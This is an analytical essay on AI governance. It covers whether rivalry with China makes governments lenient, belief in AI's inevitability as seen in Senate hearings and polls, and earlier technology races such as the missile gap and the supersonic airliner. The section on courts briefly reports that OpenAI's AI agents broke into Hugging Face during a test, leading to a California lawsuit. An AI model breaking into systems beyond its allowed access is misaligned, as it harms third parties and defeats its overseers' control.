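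The Commission explained that the technical standards needed for compliance were not ready. This reason is plausible, since a company can't easily follow a rule if nobody has settled how to measure compliance, but it is also convenient for a Commission worried about competitiveness. The proposal needed approval from the European Parliament and the member states, so it is evidence of what the Commission wanted rather than of what became law.

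Europe's rivalry with the United States and China is clearer in its spending. In 2025 the Commission announced €20 billion for "gigafactories", large computing centres for training AI. By November 2026 its president, Ursula von der Leyen, was planning seven of them for about €30 billion, according to Xinhua's *EU leaders discuss AI competitiveness, agree on Ukraine peace talks team* (2026). A government that wants to catch up can subsidise its companies without relaxing any rules.

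The New Atlantis argues that this has been happening for years. Since at least 2017, governments have funded AI research, offered tax breaks and written national strategies to get AI into use, though politicians often say that the law has fallen behind technology. The AI Act was meant to encourage businesses to develop AI by giving people enough confidence to use it. On this view, governments wanted AI to spread and were not reluctantly giving way to a technology they could no longer control. Their reasons included economic growth and better public services as well as foreign competition.

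### When rivalry leads to control

Fear of a foreign rival can also make a government stricter with its own companies. Boine's *How Narratives Are Shaping AI Law and Policy* (2026) traces the American response to China back to two matches of the board game Go. AlphaGo, an AI program built by Google's DeepMind, beat the Korean champion Lee Sedol in March 2016 and China's Ke Jie in May 2017. Two months after the second match, China published a plan to lead the world in AI by 2030. The investor Kai-Fu Lee called the matches China's "Sputnik moment", after the Soviet satellite that shocked Americans in 1957.

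Soon after China published its AI plan, American commentators and officials began to describe a new Cold War. The plan had not mentioned the United States, and Canada had published a national AI strategy earlier the same year. But the Cold War comparison made it seem natural to subsidise American chip factories, which Congress did in 2022, and to restrict what American companies could sell. Boine thinks the restrictions probably pushed China to become self-reliant, which seemed to confirm the original fear.

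Her account of the story's influence is persuasive, although the effect of the Go matches is less certain. China's government is unlikely to have written a national strategy from scratch in two months. A Cold War story also can't by itself explain a specific decision, because governments can use it to justify either helping a company or restricting it.

Export controls keep American chips out of China, but they also cost American companies sales. The AI Now Institute calls the arms race a "double-edged sword" for this reason, and reports that Nvidia and the cloud company Oracle were deeply unhappy about the controls.

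In June 2026 the US government extended the same kind of control to AI models. An executive order called for a "voluntary framework" under which companies would give the government access to their top models up to 30 days before release. The order said it did not create a licensing requirement. But on 12 June the Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models, which returned on 1 July. OpenAI initially limited the release of its GPT-5.6 model at the government's request. Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026) calls the result a licensing system in practice.

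The administration had spent 2025 attacking AI rules, but it was now deciding when American companies could release their best products. This is hard to explain if rivalry simply makes governments lenient. Ideology alone doesn't explain it either, since officials who merely disliked regulation would not have interfered with Anthropic.

The two policies make more sense together if the government mainly cares about national power. It may want American companies to develop AI quickly, without state-level rules on discrimination or consumer protection, for example, while also deciding who can use the most capable models. Rivalry would then weaken rules that protect the public and strengthen those that protect national security. Safety rules could be weakened or strengthened, depending on whether officials see a dangerous model as a security threat.

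This kind of control may do little to slow the loop. If a lab has to delay every release by 30 days, the time between releases stays the same, and the lab can keep training its next model while it waits. Having to withdraw its best products is more serious for a company, because it loses sales and may lose customers to competitors.

The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* (2026) reported in early November that the administration would not release details of the framework. Without them, outsiders can't tell how strict it is, or whether it treats all companies alike or approves models sooner for those with friends in Washington.

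### Courts, voters and China

A lenient national government may not be able to make everyone else lenient. On 16 November 2026, California, where OpenAI is based, sued the company over a July cyberattack in which its AI agents broke into the model-sharing platform Hugging Face during a test. The state alleges that the attack was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public by building AI without safeguards* (2026). If California wins, other companies will have a financial reason to be more careful, whatever federal regulators do.

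California gains a lot from its AI companies, so its lawsuit is strong evidence that a government can act against one of its own successful companies. But a state isn't responsible for national defence, and its officials may worry less about China than the president does. This difference would also explain why the federal government has tried so hard to limit state laws.

Democrats won both houses of Congress in November 2026 and will take control in January 2027, which will provide another test of whether the US government goes easy on its AI companies. The law firm WilmerHale, in *The 2026 Midterms and AI*, expects AI to top the new Congress's agenda. Transformer's *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy* (2026) adds that the AI industry's campaign groups did poorly and that groups favouring safety did well. It argues that strong legislation is now much more likely, although AI did not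 seem to decide many races and Trump would still have to sign any bill.

If the new Congress passes strict laws while competition with China is just as intense, ideology and lobbying will look like better explanations than competition for the leniency of 2025. The case that competition leads governments to defer to their companies will be stronger if Democrats start to hesitate for fear of helping China. Biden's record suggests that competition may be only part of the explanation, since his administration accepted the need to compete but attached conditions to its help.

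China also regulates AI, which weakens the claim that American rules would only benefit an unregulated rival. Since August 2023 China has required security assessments for many AI services offered to the public. On 3 November 2026 its economic planning agency said the country would speed up AI legislation and set safety standards covering the whole life of an AI system, according to ifeng's *China fits AI with a 'safety valve'* (2026).

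China has not yet turned its promise to legislate into law, and its rules may do more to control what citizens read than to prevent a catastrophe. Still, as in a coordination game, American officials would have less reason to fear adopting safety standards if they believed China was serious about its own.

### Do investors reward leniency?

Leniency completes the loop only if it makes investors more willing to fund AI. Wirecard's share price rose when its regulator protected it by banning short selling, but such a ban acts directly on the market for shares. A decision not to regulate AI would have to work by raising investors' expectations of future profit.

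Economists could measure this the same way as the effect of a star researcher's move, by looking at share prices on the days of important decisions. Suppose AI shares usually rise 1.5% when the whole market rises 1%. If they rise 4% on a day when the market rises 1% and a president cancels an AI rule, the decision may explain the extra 2.5 percentage points. Investors often guess a decision in advance, which would make the measured effect too small, and other AI news on the same day could distort it in either direction. A study would therefore need many decisions, including some that made the rules stricter.

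Anthropic's share sale is a rougher test. Demand for its shares was strong in November 2026, about five months after the government forced it to withdraw its two best models and shortly after an election that made strong AI laws more likely. Strict treatment didn't deter investors, though they might have paid even more if the government had left Anthropic alone.

Investors may even welcome some kinds of government control. A licensing system could protect the leading companies from new competitors, because a large lab can afford lawyers and government reviews, while a start-up may not be able to. Investors are less likely to welcome unpredictable control. They can estimate the cost of a published rule, but if a government can withdraw products without warning, they can't predict which company will be affected next.

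Leniency can also cost investors money later. The 737 MAX reached the market sooner and more cheaply because the FAA accepted so much of Boeing's own work, but it was still grounded 18 months after the second crash. BaFin's protection helped Wirecard's shareholders for a little over a year, until the company collapsed.

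## What hearings, speeches and polls show about belief in inevitability

Officials may also choose not to regulate AI companies because they think no rule could change AI's course. Some American senators have said so publicly. Polls show clearly what ordinary Americans want from AI, but they provide little evidence about what people think is possible.

### Six Senate hearings

Rachel Leach's *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI* examines six hearings that a US Senate subcommittee held on AI in 2023 and 2024, with 21 witnesses and 15 hours of testimony. Leach grouped selected statements from the testimony into themes, looking for shared ways of understanding AI, especially those that drew on older ideas of progress or on the industry's view of the public interest.

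She found that industry witnesses and senators often said that AI would bring enormous benefits, that nobody could stop it, and that American companies were building it in line with American values.

Leach says the witnesses overwhelmingly represented the technology industry, but her list of them is more mixed. She lists eight of the 21 purely as industry representatives. Another five had past or present ties to the industry, including the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, who had signed a 2023 open letter calling for a six-month pause in training the most powerful models. The rest were four academics, three people from the news media and one state official.

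William Dally, chief scientist of the chipmaker Nvidia, made the plainest argument from inevitability. "The AI genie is already out of the bottle," he said, because the algorithms are public and anyone can send software around the world "at the press of a button". This is a good argument about programs that people have already published, but it is much weaker for future frontier models, which need huge numbers of specialised chips that customs officers can intercept. When Dally testified, the US government was already restricting sales of Nvidia's best chips to China.

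Senator Richard Blumenthal, who chaired the subcommittee, acknowledged that experts had asked for a pause but said, "I don't think it's going to happen." He compared AI to a gold rush, with everybody hurrying towards the gold and few law enforcers to prevent crimes. Leach concludes that belief in inevitability led Blumenthal to dismiss any law that would slow AI or meaningfully shape it. That goes too far, since the next hearing Blumenthal chaired was called "Legislating on Artificial Intelligence". A gold rush is also a poor image of technological determinism, because it happens when people expect others to get there first, and a government can police it.

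The study is good evidence that senators and industry witnesses talked about AI in similar ways, but much weaker evidence that the witnesses persuaded the senators. Senator Cory Booker said there was "no way to put this genie in the bottle" at the first hearing, and Dally did not use the metaphor until the third. Both men may have been repeating a common phrase. Leach also gives examples of each theme without counting how often it came up, and some of her examples depend on interpretation. For instance, she infers that Sam Altman of OpenAI assumed AI was inevitable, because he described only two options: releasing AI gradually, or building it in secret and releasing it all at once. He never told the senators it was inevitable, and another reader might think he was only talking about when to release it.

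To test whether the companies influenced senators, a researcher would need to know what the senators believed before they heard from the companies. For example, the researcher could compare subcommittee members' statements about AI before and after the hearings with other senators' statements from the same months. If only the members began to call AI unstoppable, the testimony would be a likely cause.

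### Inevitable, unless

Oldenburg and Papyshev (2025), in *The Stories We Govern By*, find a belief in inevitability among people who agree about almost nothing else. They compare three texts:

| Text | Expected future | What could change it |
|---|---|---|
| *The Problem*, by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which warns of human extinction | Superintelligence disempowers or kills everyone | Governments jointly halt or strictly limit development |
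| *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto*, by the investor Marc Andreessen | Free markets and technology bring abundance | Regulation and pessimism hold it back |
| The research philosophy of the Distributed AI Research Institute (DAIR), which studies present harms | AI deepens existing inequality | Communities resist and redirect research |

Oldenburg and Papyshev conclude that all three texts present AI's future as predetermined unless people adopt the remedy that the text recommends.

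The word "unless" is important because it leaves room for a different outcome. MIRI asks for an international "off switch", which would be pointless if nobody could use it. DAIR treats refusing to build a harmful system as a legitimate choice. Even Andreessen regards regulators as a serious obstacle, which they could not be if the outcome were fixed. None of these positions is determinism of the kind that Barnett and colleagues defend, and they may also affect readers differently. In the speed-limit experiments, people accepted a restriction they thought certain and resisted one they thought only likely.

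The comparison covers only one text per camp, so it can't show how common these views are, and Oldenburg and Papyshev do not study how the views reach policymakers. They cite a broader analysis by Bareis and Katzenbach, who found in 2022 that policy documents from China, the United States, France and Germany all described AI as inevitable and disruptive. Bareis and Katzenbach think such language helps to lock governments in, because an investment based on a promise creates pressure to deliver. But a government asking for money for AI has an obvious reason to call it inevitable, so its strategy may overstate how strongly its officials believe this.

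### Who says there is a race to superintelligence?

Leach points out a contradiction in the industry's testimony that AI was unstoppable and that strict rules would stall it. The two claims are compatible if someone is bound to build advanced AI, but not necessarily an American company. The case against regulation then depends on a foreign rival, which in American debates is nearly always China.

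In 2025, Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a professor at Cambridge, and the independent researcher Kristy Loke argued in The Wire China that China was not racing to build AGI. They wrote that its government wanted businesses to use AI so that the economy would depend less on cheap exports. Most of its influential advisers doubted that AGI was imminent, and its leaders had not made it a national goal. Ó hÉigeartaigh and Loke wrote that the race was between American companies, which used the threat of Chinese AGI to ask for more energy infrastructure, fewer state laws and access to copyrighted data.

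Ó hÉigeartaigh and other colleagues later traced the story's history, which one of them summarised in *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* (Transformer, 2026). In 2017 Altman reportedly told US intelligence officials that China had begun an "AGI Manhattan Project" and that OpenAI needed billions of dollars from the government to keep up. One official concluded that this was a sales pitch. In 2018 Mark Zuckerberg warned the Senate that restricting facial recognition would leave America behind Chinese competitors. When California considered an AI safety bill in 2024, the bill would "let China take the lead on AI", according to a website funded by Andreessen's firm.

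Fear of AGI, as well as commercial interest, seems to have spread the idea of a race. Transformer also describes researchers who worried about AI's dangers, took jobs in the Biden administration and helped design its limits on chip exports. The article discloses that some of the institutions behind that policy had the same main funder as Transformer.

Evidence from 2026 mostly supports Ó hÉigeartaigh's account of the Chinese government. Transformer reports that China's main plan for AI, the AI+ Initiative, does not mention AGI or superintelligence. In the five-year plan released in March, the government says it will "explore development paths for general artificial intelligence", which shows some interest but no commitment to a particular approach. China's economic planning agency has compared AI to the steam engine and electricity, which benefit countries that use them widely. The government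 has also not pooled the country's computing power, as a national AGI project would probably require. A secret project might not appear in a published plan, but such a large concentration of chips would be hard to hide.

His argument is weaker when applied to Chinese companies. The heads of DeepSeek, Zhipu AI and Alibaba have said they want to build AGI. Zhipu has raised only about $2 billion, whereas Microsoft alone has put $13 billion into OpenAI. But Chinese labs have less capital and fewer advanced chips, and these limits may explain their lower spending more than a lack of interest in AGI does. The Lowy Institute describes them as "doggedly in pursuit" of American models and expects them to follow closely if an American lab achieves superintelligence.

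Chinese state media also describe AI as a contest. *The 'AI Arms Race' is Unhinged* (Liu and Widder, 2026) compares how officials and internet users in both countries discussed DeepSeek's January 2025 model. The state news agency Xinhua celebrated the model as an "arrival out of nowhere" that had put China ahead. Another article on Xinhua's website said it had shattered the illusion that American export controls could hold Chinese AI back. These articles are about national pride and independence from American technology, and say little about who will build superintelligence first.

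The story of a race to superintelligence comes mainly from the United States, although rivalry over AI exists on both sides. The American version also has support at the top of government. As Rendall and colleagues note, a US government commission recommended a Manhattan-style AGI programme in 2024, and President Trump has declared, "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!"

### Can the story make itself true?

Contributors to a Cambridge essay collection published in June 2026 warn that the arms-race story could become self-fulfilling, which they consider more important than whether it is accurate, according to Computer Weekly's *Martha Lane Fox and other experts see AI arms race as damaging*. Liu and Widder describe one way this could happen. The United States restricted exports of its best chips, so Nvidia sold China a weaker version. DeepSeek trained a strong model on the weaker chips, and American officials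 cited its success as a reason for more controls.

In 2025 Samm Sacks of the think tank New America was at an AI conference in Shanghai when the White House released its action plan. According to Transformer, a Chinese participant told a meeting there that the plan's opening line, about a race for global dominance, made things very hard for people in China who were arguing for safety rules. This is only one person's account, but it is what one would expect in a coordination game.

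The effect on investment is more doubtful. Asia Society's *Misdiagnosing the U.S.–China AI Race* attributes hundreds of billions of dollars in planned capital expenditure to the belief that the first country to reach AGI will gain a lasting advantage. But customer demand probably explains much of that spending.

### What Americans want

Most Americans would like AI to develop more slowly. A poll reported in Axios' *Americans to business* (2025) asked people to choose between careful development and faster breakthroughs. More recent polls asked about AI's speed, including Pew Research Center's *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly* (2026) and a survey by the Associated Press and the research organisation NORC, described in Ortutay and Sanders' *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (2026). Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Artificial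 Intelligence* (2026) asked about regulation.

| Source | Date and sample | Question, in brief | Answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Axios | Published May 2025, Americans | Should companies develop AI slowly and get it right, or quickly despite mistakes? | Slowly 77%, quickly 23% |
| Pew Research Center | 17–23 February 2026, 5,119 US adults | At what pace is AI advancing? | Too quickly 63%, about right 19%, too slowly 2%, not sure 16% |
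| Annenberg Public Policy Center | 16 June–19 July 2026, 1,320 US adults | How much has the government done to regulate AI? | Too little 68%, about right 22%, too much 8% |
| Ortutay and Sanders | Published October 2026, US adults | At what speed is AI developing? | Too fast 64%, about right 27%, too slow 8% |

In a poll from late May and early June by YouGov (2026), 71% of Democrats and 66% of Republicans said AI was advancing too quickly. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* reported in September that Americans wanted to slow AI's development but not stop it.

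The public seems less persuaded by the race with China than politicians are. Ortutay and Sanders report that about eight in ten adults thought it very or extremely important for the government to keep AI under human control, while slightly under half said the same about competing with China.

### Can AI be slowed?

Pollsters rarely ask whether anyone could slow AI down. The Annenberg Public Policy Center surveyed people twice in 2026, on subjects from children's safety to electricity bills, but didn't ask this question either time. RealClearPolling's *To AI or Not To AI?* comes closest to addressing it, describing Americans as anxious about AI "even as they see its expansion as all but inevitable". It cites an Ipsos poll in which 63% of adults said AI products made them nervous and the same share expected to use AI tools more in future. But people can expect to use a product more because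 they like it or because their employer has bought it, so the answer doesn't show whether they think a government could slow the development of more powerful models.

Surveys of AI researchers are usually about when AI will reach a certain level of ability. Rendall and colleagues cite a 2023 survey of 2,778 experts, whose combined forecast gave AI a 50% chance of outperforming humans at nearly all tasks by 2047. The experts were told to assume that science would continue without major disruption, so their forecasts can't show whether a government could disrupt it.

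Some polling suggests that Americans are not resigned to AI's development. Between the Annenberg Public Policy Center's two surveys, taken about four months apart, opposition to new data centres in people's own area rose from 49% to 61%. It rose from 39% to 54% among Republicans and from 48% to 60% among people who often used AI. The increase was about as large among the 1,241 people who answered both surveys, so a change in who took part can't explain it. People are unlikely to change their minds so quickly about something they think they can't influence. But blocking a local data centre is much easier than slowing the whole industry, since the company may build it elsewhere.

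People seldom campaign for something they consider impossible, so it would matter if far more people thought AI should be slowed than thought it could be. Suppose 64% of voters want AI to slow down, but only those who think it can be slowed will change their vote over it. If a quarter of the 64% think so, the issue will change the votes of 16% of voters, and if three-quarters do, 48%. Polls asking whether AI should slow down would show the same result in both cases, but a senator would face much more pressure in the second.

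Pollsters could usefully ask first whether the government could slow AI if it tried, and then what would stop it from succeeding. Some people might answer that other voters don't care, and showing them existing polls could correct that mistake at almost no cost. Others might say that China would carry on, and a way to check what China was doing would persuade them more than another poll. Neither polls nor checks on China would help much if most people thought the technology itself was unstoppable.

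### Forecast or tactic?

Someone who calls AI's advance inevitable may be making an accurate forecast. Blumenthal predicted that AI development would not pause, and the six-month pause that experts had requested never happened. People without a product to sell have also described very strong incentives to develop AI. Leach reports that the computer scientist Stuart Russell told the senators AGI could be worth at least $14 quadrillion, "a huge magnet in the future pulling us forward". Yet Russell had signed the letter asking for a pause, so he evidently thought people could hold off for a while.

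Speakers use the idea of an AI race to support whatever policy suits them, which suggests that it is a tactic. Anthropic has argued that America must limit China's access to chips to stay ahead, while Nvidia, which sells the chips, says America wins by "sharing our technologies with the world", according to Transformer. The Biden and Trump administrations also used the race to justify nearly opposite policies. This evidence is not conclusive, because people who sincerely believe in a race can disagree about how to win it.

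A stricter test would compare what a company tells different audiences. Companies that sell shares to the American public must warn investors about serious risks to their business. If a company told shareholders that new laws could slow the whole industry, but told senators that no law could, at least one statement would not be an honest forecast. A sincere forecaster should also be willing to give a date and a probability, and to revise them when the evidence changes. Nine years after Altman reportedly described a Chinese Manhattan Project for AGI, there is still no public sign of one.

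Blumenthal's forecast was partly about what he and his colleagues would choose to do, because he led the subcommittee that could have drafted a law to pause AI. Checking later whether the forecast came true is therefore less helpful than it seems.

It would be more revealing to ask such people what would happen if the United States and China both agreed to limit the most powerful models and let inspectors check. A determinist should answer that AI would arrive almost as soon. Someone who answers that it would take much longer believes only that the two governments will not agree, not that AI's path is inevitable.

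## Government-led races: the atomic bomb, missiles, supersonic airliners and 1980s computing

Outsiders can only guess how hard China is trying to build superintelligence. For four earlier technology races, archives, satellite photographs and participants' memories have since shown what the rival was doing. Taxpayers funded most of these races, so the self-reinforcing loop began with officials' beliefs about a foreign rival rather than investors' hopes of profit.

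### The atomic bomb

The United States began the Manhattan Project in 1942, mainly because scientists feared that Germany would build an atomic bomb first. This fear attracted people who would otherwise have refused to work on such a weapon, including the physicist Joseph Rotblat, who joined from Britain. *Leaving the Manhatten Project* (Miller, 2005) quotes his later explanation that only the threat to retaliate with an Allied bomb could stop Germany from using one. Rotblat did not want the Allies to drop the bomb at all.

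Rotblat recalls in *Rotblat Account* that General Leslie Groves, who ran the project, said over dinner in March 1944 that its real purpose was to subdue the Soviet Union, then an ally. Late that year Rotblat learned that Germany had given up its bomb project long before. He had stayed until then, he recalls in *Joseph Rotblat*, because he could not be sure that the Germans wouldn't find a shortcut. He resigned and sailed for Britain on Christmas Eve. Holdren, in *Retrospective*, calls him the only scientist to leave the project on moral grounds.

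The others kept working, and in August 1945, three months after Germany surrendered, the United States dropped two atomic bombs on Japan. When Rotblat asked colleagues why they had stayed, most said they were curious whether their calculations would prove right. Some thought the bomb would save American lives by ending the war with Japan, and some agreed with Rotblat but feared for their careers. He believed most of the scientists had no moral scruples about the work. These are one man's recollections, published forty years later, but the motives are plausible, and none depended on Germany.

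A nearly finished project is also easier to justify than a new one, so a government can continue it for a much weaker reason than it needed to start. Suppose a bomb costs $2 billion and the government has already spent $1.5 billion (invented figures). Starting made sense only if the bomb was worth at least $2 billion to the government, but finishing makes sense if it is worth more than $500 million.

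A government-led race can keep its momentum without a feedback loop. Leslie Groves, who directed the Manhattan Project, had a single customer, the US government, so he did not have to keep impressing investors. Secrecy took the place of lenient regulation, since few members of Congress knew what they were paying for.

Secrecy also kept Rotblat's resignation from influencing his colleagues. Intelligence officers had compiled a file accusing him of planning to pass secrets to the Soviet Union. He showed that the accusations were false, but the head of intelligence still forbade him to tell colleagues why he was leaving, so he had to say he was worried about his wife in Poland. Jan Leike, by contrast, could explain in public why he left OpenAI.

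In Rotblat's account, his colleagues kept working for reasons other than a belief that the bomb was inevitable. Those with doubts mostly put off the debate until after the first test, when the weapon already existed. The physicist Niels Bohr had told Rotblat that he feared a nuclear arms race between East and West. The United States had set out to beat Germany, which dropped out of the race, but ended up competing with the Soviet Union, which tested its own bomb in 1949.

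### The missile gap

In 1957 the Soviet Union tested the first intercontinental ballistic missile, which could carry a nuclear warhead to the United States, and launched the satellite Sputnik. American politicians began to warn of a "missile gap". John F. Kennedy, then a senator running for re-election, used the phrase in August 1958. According to the encyclopedia article *Missile gap*, the columnist Joseph Alsop wrote the next year that the Soviet Union might have 1,500 missiles by 1963, when the United States would have 130.

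Intelligence agencies were less extreme but also badly wrong. A secret memo, *Briefing Notes re Soviet Capabilities for Long Range Attack* (1961), lists the forecasts they had made in 1960:

| Forecaster | Soviet ICBMs ready to launch, mid-1961 | Mid-1963 |
|---|---|---|
| Army and Navy | 50 | 200 |
| CIA | 150 | 400 |
| Air Force | 200 | 700 |

In September 1961 the agencies cut their estimate to between 10 and 25 launchers, in the State Department's *National Intelligence Estimate, NIE 11–8/1–61, September 21* (1961). The real number of missiles was 4, according to *Missile gap*. The CIA's forecast for mid-1961 was therefore nearly 40 times too high, and even the low end of the September estimate was more than double the real number.

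The highest forecast came from the Air Force, which stood to gain most from a large ICBM programme, and the lowest from the two services that competed with it for money. This suggests that the services' interests affected their judgement, although the evidence was thin enough for honest disagreement. An internal history by the CIA (1975) dates the agencies' dispute over the size and pace of the Soviet programme to two estimates of late 1959. British analysts made more accurate estimates of Soviet ICBMs from much the same raw intelligence, so the American mistake wasn't an unavoidable result of the evidence.

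The comparison behind the gap was also lopsided. The CIA's *What was the Missile Gap?* explains that it set the missiles the United States had already planned against forecasts of what the Soviet Union would have. A government's own plans have to fit its budget, but analysts can easily imagine a rival that builds everything it can.

The CIA later denied that its estimates had caused the crisis. *Intelligence Aspects of the "Missile Gap"* (1968) attributed it to the impression Soviet missile tests and space flights had made on analysts, politicians and the public. The agency had an obvious interest in this conclusion, but Sputnik did alarm Americans before most of the inflated forecasts existed. According to Military Wiki, the CIA's director told Kennedy in July 1960 that the estimates differed, but the gap remained an issue in that year's presidential election.

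In January 1961 the new defence secretary, Robert McNamara, and his deputy Roswell Gilpatric, who strongly believed in the missile gap, examined the satellite photographs themselves. Soviet launchers were large and should have been easy to see, but the two men found none. The following month McNamara said there was no evidence of a large Soviet effort to build ICBMs.

American spending did not fall when the fear of a missile gap faded. The United States went on to deploy about 1,000 Minuteman missiles, and by around 1970 the Soviet Union had overtaken it in ICBMs. Soviet leaders would probably have built many missiles anyway, but the American build-up gave them a strong reason to hurry. The mistaken belief that the Soviet Union was ahead may therefore have contributed to its later lead.

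### The supersonic airliner

In the early 1960s Britain and France were planning Concorde, a supersonic airliner, and the Soviet Union was developing a similar plane, the Tu-144. In June 1963, after the airline Pan American took options on six Concordes, President Kennedy announced an American supersonic transport (SST).

*The Supersonic Transport*, a chapter of the 1970s book *Advice and Dissent*, attributes Kennedy's decision to the belief among officials and the aircraft industry that supersonic flight was the "next inevitable advance" in commercial aviation, and to their fear that foreign control of the market would damage American prestige, trade and industry. They appeared to know that the technology was premature, but felt they could not escape international competition. Kennedy's proposal used market forecasts from the Stanford Research Institute, which had found "no economic justification"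 for the programme.

Kennedy named three dangers that could justify changing or ending the project: technical problems that engineers couldn't solve, poor economics, and sonic booms that the public wouldn't tolerate. The project ran into all three. Boeing won the contract with a movable-wing design, then admitted that the machinery was too heavy. The plane's planned weight grew from 350,000 to 750,000 pounds, and it would have burned about twice as much fuel per seat-mile as Boeing's 747.

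The government tested sonic booms on Oklahoma City in 1964, eight times a day for five months. More than 15,000 people complained, and only 73% of residents polled thought they could learn to live with the noise. The average test boom was weaker than the one the final airliner design would have made while cruising.

The FAA, which was later lenient with Boeing over the 737 MAX, ran the supersonic airliner project. It was therefore sponsoring a plane whose noise and safety it was supposed to judge. The physicist Richard Garwin, who had reviewed the project for the White House, told Congress that whenever Boeing missed a specification, the FAA issued an easier one.

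President Nixon ordered two reviews of the supersonic airliner program in 1969. One panel concluded that the threat from foreign competition "was not materializing", and the other, led by Richard Garwin, recommended ending government support. Nixon continued the program anyway, saying that he wanted the United States to keep leading the world in air transport. His administration tried to keep both reviews secret.

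At first Congress supported the supersonic airliner. Washington State, where Boeing built its planes, had two powerful senators who could reward or punish colleagues through the spending they controlled. William Shurcliff, a physicist in Boston, had been campaigning against sonic booms since 1967. He spent most of his evenings writing letters and newsletters, and his league grew to about 4,000 members.

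Pressure on senators worked much less well once their voters were paying attention. In 1970, an election year, the SST became a national issue. Garwin testified that it would make as much airport noise as 50 jumbo jets taking off together. When the Transportation Department sent members of Congress a map of the contracts their states would receive, the economist George Eads prepared one showing that all but a few states would pay more in taxes than they got back.

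The House approved funding for the supersonic airliner in 1970 by 176 votes to 172, but the Senate rejected it that December. In March 1971 the House voted against the plane by 215 to 204 and the Senate by 51 to 46, even though Nixon personally lobbied undecided senators (The Harvard Crimson's *Senate Defeats SST*). An attempt to revive the project in May failed by a wider margin, 58 to 37 (The Press' *S.S.T. Vote*, 1971). *The Supersonic Transport* concludes that Congress finally dropped the plane because it had better uses for the money, though environmental worries had made the project famous.

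The government had spent nearly $1 billion. Airlines had ordered 122 of the planes, and the cancellation led to 7,500 layoffs, according to HistoryLink. *The Space Shuttle Decision* describes how Washington stepped in that same year to support large aerospace companies, so Congress had not turned against the industry in general.

No lasting race followed, because the competitors had little to gain. Concorde entered service in 1976 with only two airlines, both state-owned, and the Tu-144 carried passengers for less than a year. American withdrawal also reduced the potential market. With no supersonic airliner of its own to protect, the US government had less reason to tolerate sonic booms, and in 1972 the FAA prohibited commercial jets from making them over land. The ban also stopped foreign airliners from flying supersonically across the United States. An editorial in The Press (1971) predicted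 that the American vote would encourage opponents of supersonic flight in Britain and France.

Barnett and colleagues could reasonably reply that the supersonic airliner was easy to give up because it offered no decisive advantage. Presidents and airline executives had believed that it did, however, so the case shows that experts can mistake an optional technology for an inevitable one. It is weaker evidence of what governments do when a technology does offer a decisive advantage.

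### Japan's Fifth Generation and its rivals

The fourth race was about AI itself. In 1981 Japan presented plans for a "Fifth Generation" of computers, which would reason logically, work out what their users wanted and do it. The government's project ran from 1982 to 1992. It cost ¥54 billion, or about $417 million, and employed around 100 young engineers, according to *A Retrospective and Prospects of the Fifth Generation Computer Project* (Ishikawa, 1993).

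American computer scientists reacted with alarm. Michael Dertouzos of MIT feared that Japan would be first to turn American research into products, and recalled that he "got on the horn and started screaming". At the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), which funds research for the US military, Robert Kahn was already planning a large programme in chips, computer design and AI. He justified the cost by citing competition from Japan, which he said planned to spend five times as much as the United States on general AI technology.

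Kahn's boss, Robert Cooper, was less worried. *Strategic Computing* (Roland and Shiman, 2002) reports that he did not consider the Japanese project a major threat, but found it very useful politically for getting money. Many members of Congress were more alarmed by Japan than by the Soviet Union. Officials can therefore use a rival to start a race without believing in the danger themselves.

DARPA's plan, *Strategic Computing* (1983), opens with the needs of defence and recent advances in computing. It promised a new generation of "machine intelligence technology". Planned uses included a self-driving vehicle, an assistant for fighter pilots and a battle management system. DARPA spent $1 billion on the programme over ten years, more than twice what Japan spent on the project that had helped to justify it. The comparison is rough because the American programme covered a wider range of technologies.

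Companies responded too. In 1982 the head of Control Data, a computer maker, called a meeting of industry leaders that led to a joint research company, the Microelectronics and Computer Technology Corporation (MCC). Its members invested about $300 million over eight years. IBM and AT&T stayed out, perhaps because the Justice Department had recently investigated them for abusing their market power. In 1984 Congress reduced the legal risk of such cooperation, and by 1991 companies had registered more than 173 research consortia. The legal change is a fairly good example of foreign competition leading to more lenient rules, although it helped companies in many industries, not just those competing with Japan.

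Britain responded with the Alvey programme, a five-year, £350 million effort by government and industry. In 1983 ministers said the computer industry had asked for the committee behind it because of the "increasing threat of overseas competition" (Hansard, 1983). The next year, a member of the House of Lords said Japan's project had marked a new epoch (Hansard, 1984). In *Policy-making in information technology*, Keliher (1987) asks why a government that advocated free markets put public money into one of Britain's fastest-growing industries. Fear of a foreign rival was probably part of the reason, as it was for the SST.

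The European Commission set up the ESPRIT research programme after European delegates heard Japan's plans, according to the *Report on the Success of Japan's Fifth Generation Project*. The report was part of the project's final evaluation, so there was some reason for it to emphasise Japan's influence abroad.

None of these programmes produced a thinking machine. Japan's ended in 1992, having missed many of its goals, and the government offered the software free to anyone, including foreigners. According to a New York Times article reproduced in Watkins's *The Fifth Generation Project in Japan*, the computer industry had moved in another direction since 1982. The project did train hundreds, perhaps thousands, of engineers in advanced computer science.

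In Britain, a committee asked for another $1.5 billion to build on Alvey (Stansell, *U.K. Panel Seeks $1.5 Billion to Extend Alvey Computer Project*). In April 1988 a minister confirmed that there had been no follow-up, though the government was paying for a smaller programme and taking part in the next stage of ESPRIT (Hansard, 1988). Oakley, who had directed Alvey, concluded in *Look Back in Alvey* that supporting research was not enough to build a high-technology industry. He credited the programme with indirect benefits, including a pool of skilled technologists.

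DARPA's programme ended so quietly in June 1993 that, in Roland and Shiman's words, "only the accountants noticed". Its successes included DART, a planning tool that helped the army move a corps from Europe to the Persian Gulf in 1990. Computers also became much faster, but the AI software could not make good use of the extra speed. DARPA had already turned to high-performance computing, for which the White House requested $638 million across the government for 1992. Funding for computing outlasted both the goal of machine intelligence and the Japanese project.

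Roland and Shiman explain the programme largely through people and politics, including Cooper's dealings with Kahn and President Reagan's defence build-up. In *ARPA and SCI*, a review of their book, Gwern argues that the failures had little to do with people. The programme relied on expert systems, which apply thousands of rules written by specialists, and these systems became unmanageable as they grew. Computers were also far too slow for tasks such as driving.

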